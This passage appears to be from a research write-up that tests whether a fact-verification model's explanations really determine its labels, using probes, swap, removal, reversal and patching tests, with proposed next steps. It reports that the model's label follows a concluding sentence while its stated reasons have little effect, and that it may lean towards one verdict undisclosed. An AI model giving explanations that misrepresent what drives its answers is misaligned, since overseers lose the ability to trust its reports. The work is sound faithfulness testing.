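| Fresh classifier | 96% from hidden states, 94% from word counts | The label is decodable, but the wording nearly accounts for it | Remove concluding sentences and refit both |
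| Leakage-adjusted simulatability | 360 leaking examples with a gain of 0.10, and 40 others with −0.05 | The raw gain of 0.085 shrinks to 0.025, and explanations help only when they leak | Test more non-leaking examples |
| Swap | Labels follow 91% of full explanations, 88% of reversed conclusions and 9% of reasons without a conclusion | The model copies its label from the conclusion | Retrain without concluding sentences |
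| Removal | 6% of labels change | The input is usually enough | Repeat on harder statements |
| Reversed statements | The model contradicts itself on 14 of 200 pairs, supporting both statements in 12 | It may lean towards SUPPORTS without disclosing this | Check the 14 pairs for ambiguity and resample them |
| Patching with identical wording | 38% of labels change when the states come from an input with the other label, and 4% when the label is the same | The explanation's states carry the verdict from the input | Delete the input and recompute the states from the text |

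The breakdown by sentence and the removal test suggest that the model works out a verdict from the input, writes a conclusion that matches it, and copies the conclusion into the label. The reasons in between have little effect. The patching result fits this account, because the explanation's states carry a verdict that isn't stated in its words. The 91% swap result alone would make it look as if the label depended strongly on the explanation as a whole.

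The developer should remove concluding sentences from the training explanations, retrain, and repeat the swap with reasons alone. Raising the weight on the consistency loss wouldn't help, since the label is already easy to decode. With 200 swaps per test, the 9% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so a rise to 12% could be due to chance. A rise to 60% would show that the reasons had started to affect the label, as long as swaps between examples with the same label still changed very little.

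If the rate stays near 9%, the statements are probably too easy for the model to need its reasons. The developer could then train on statements that the model gets wrong when it has to answer immediately. If the reasons start to matter, the next test should add hints or other cues to the input, because a model can use every reason it writes and still leave out something else that changed its label.
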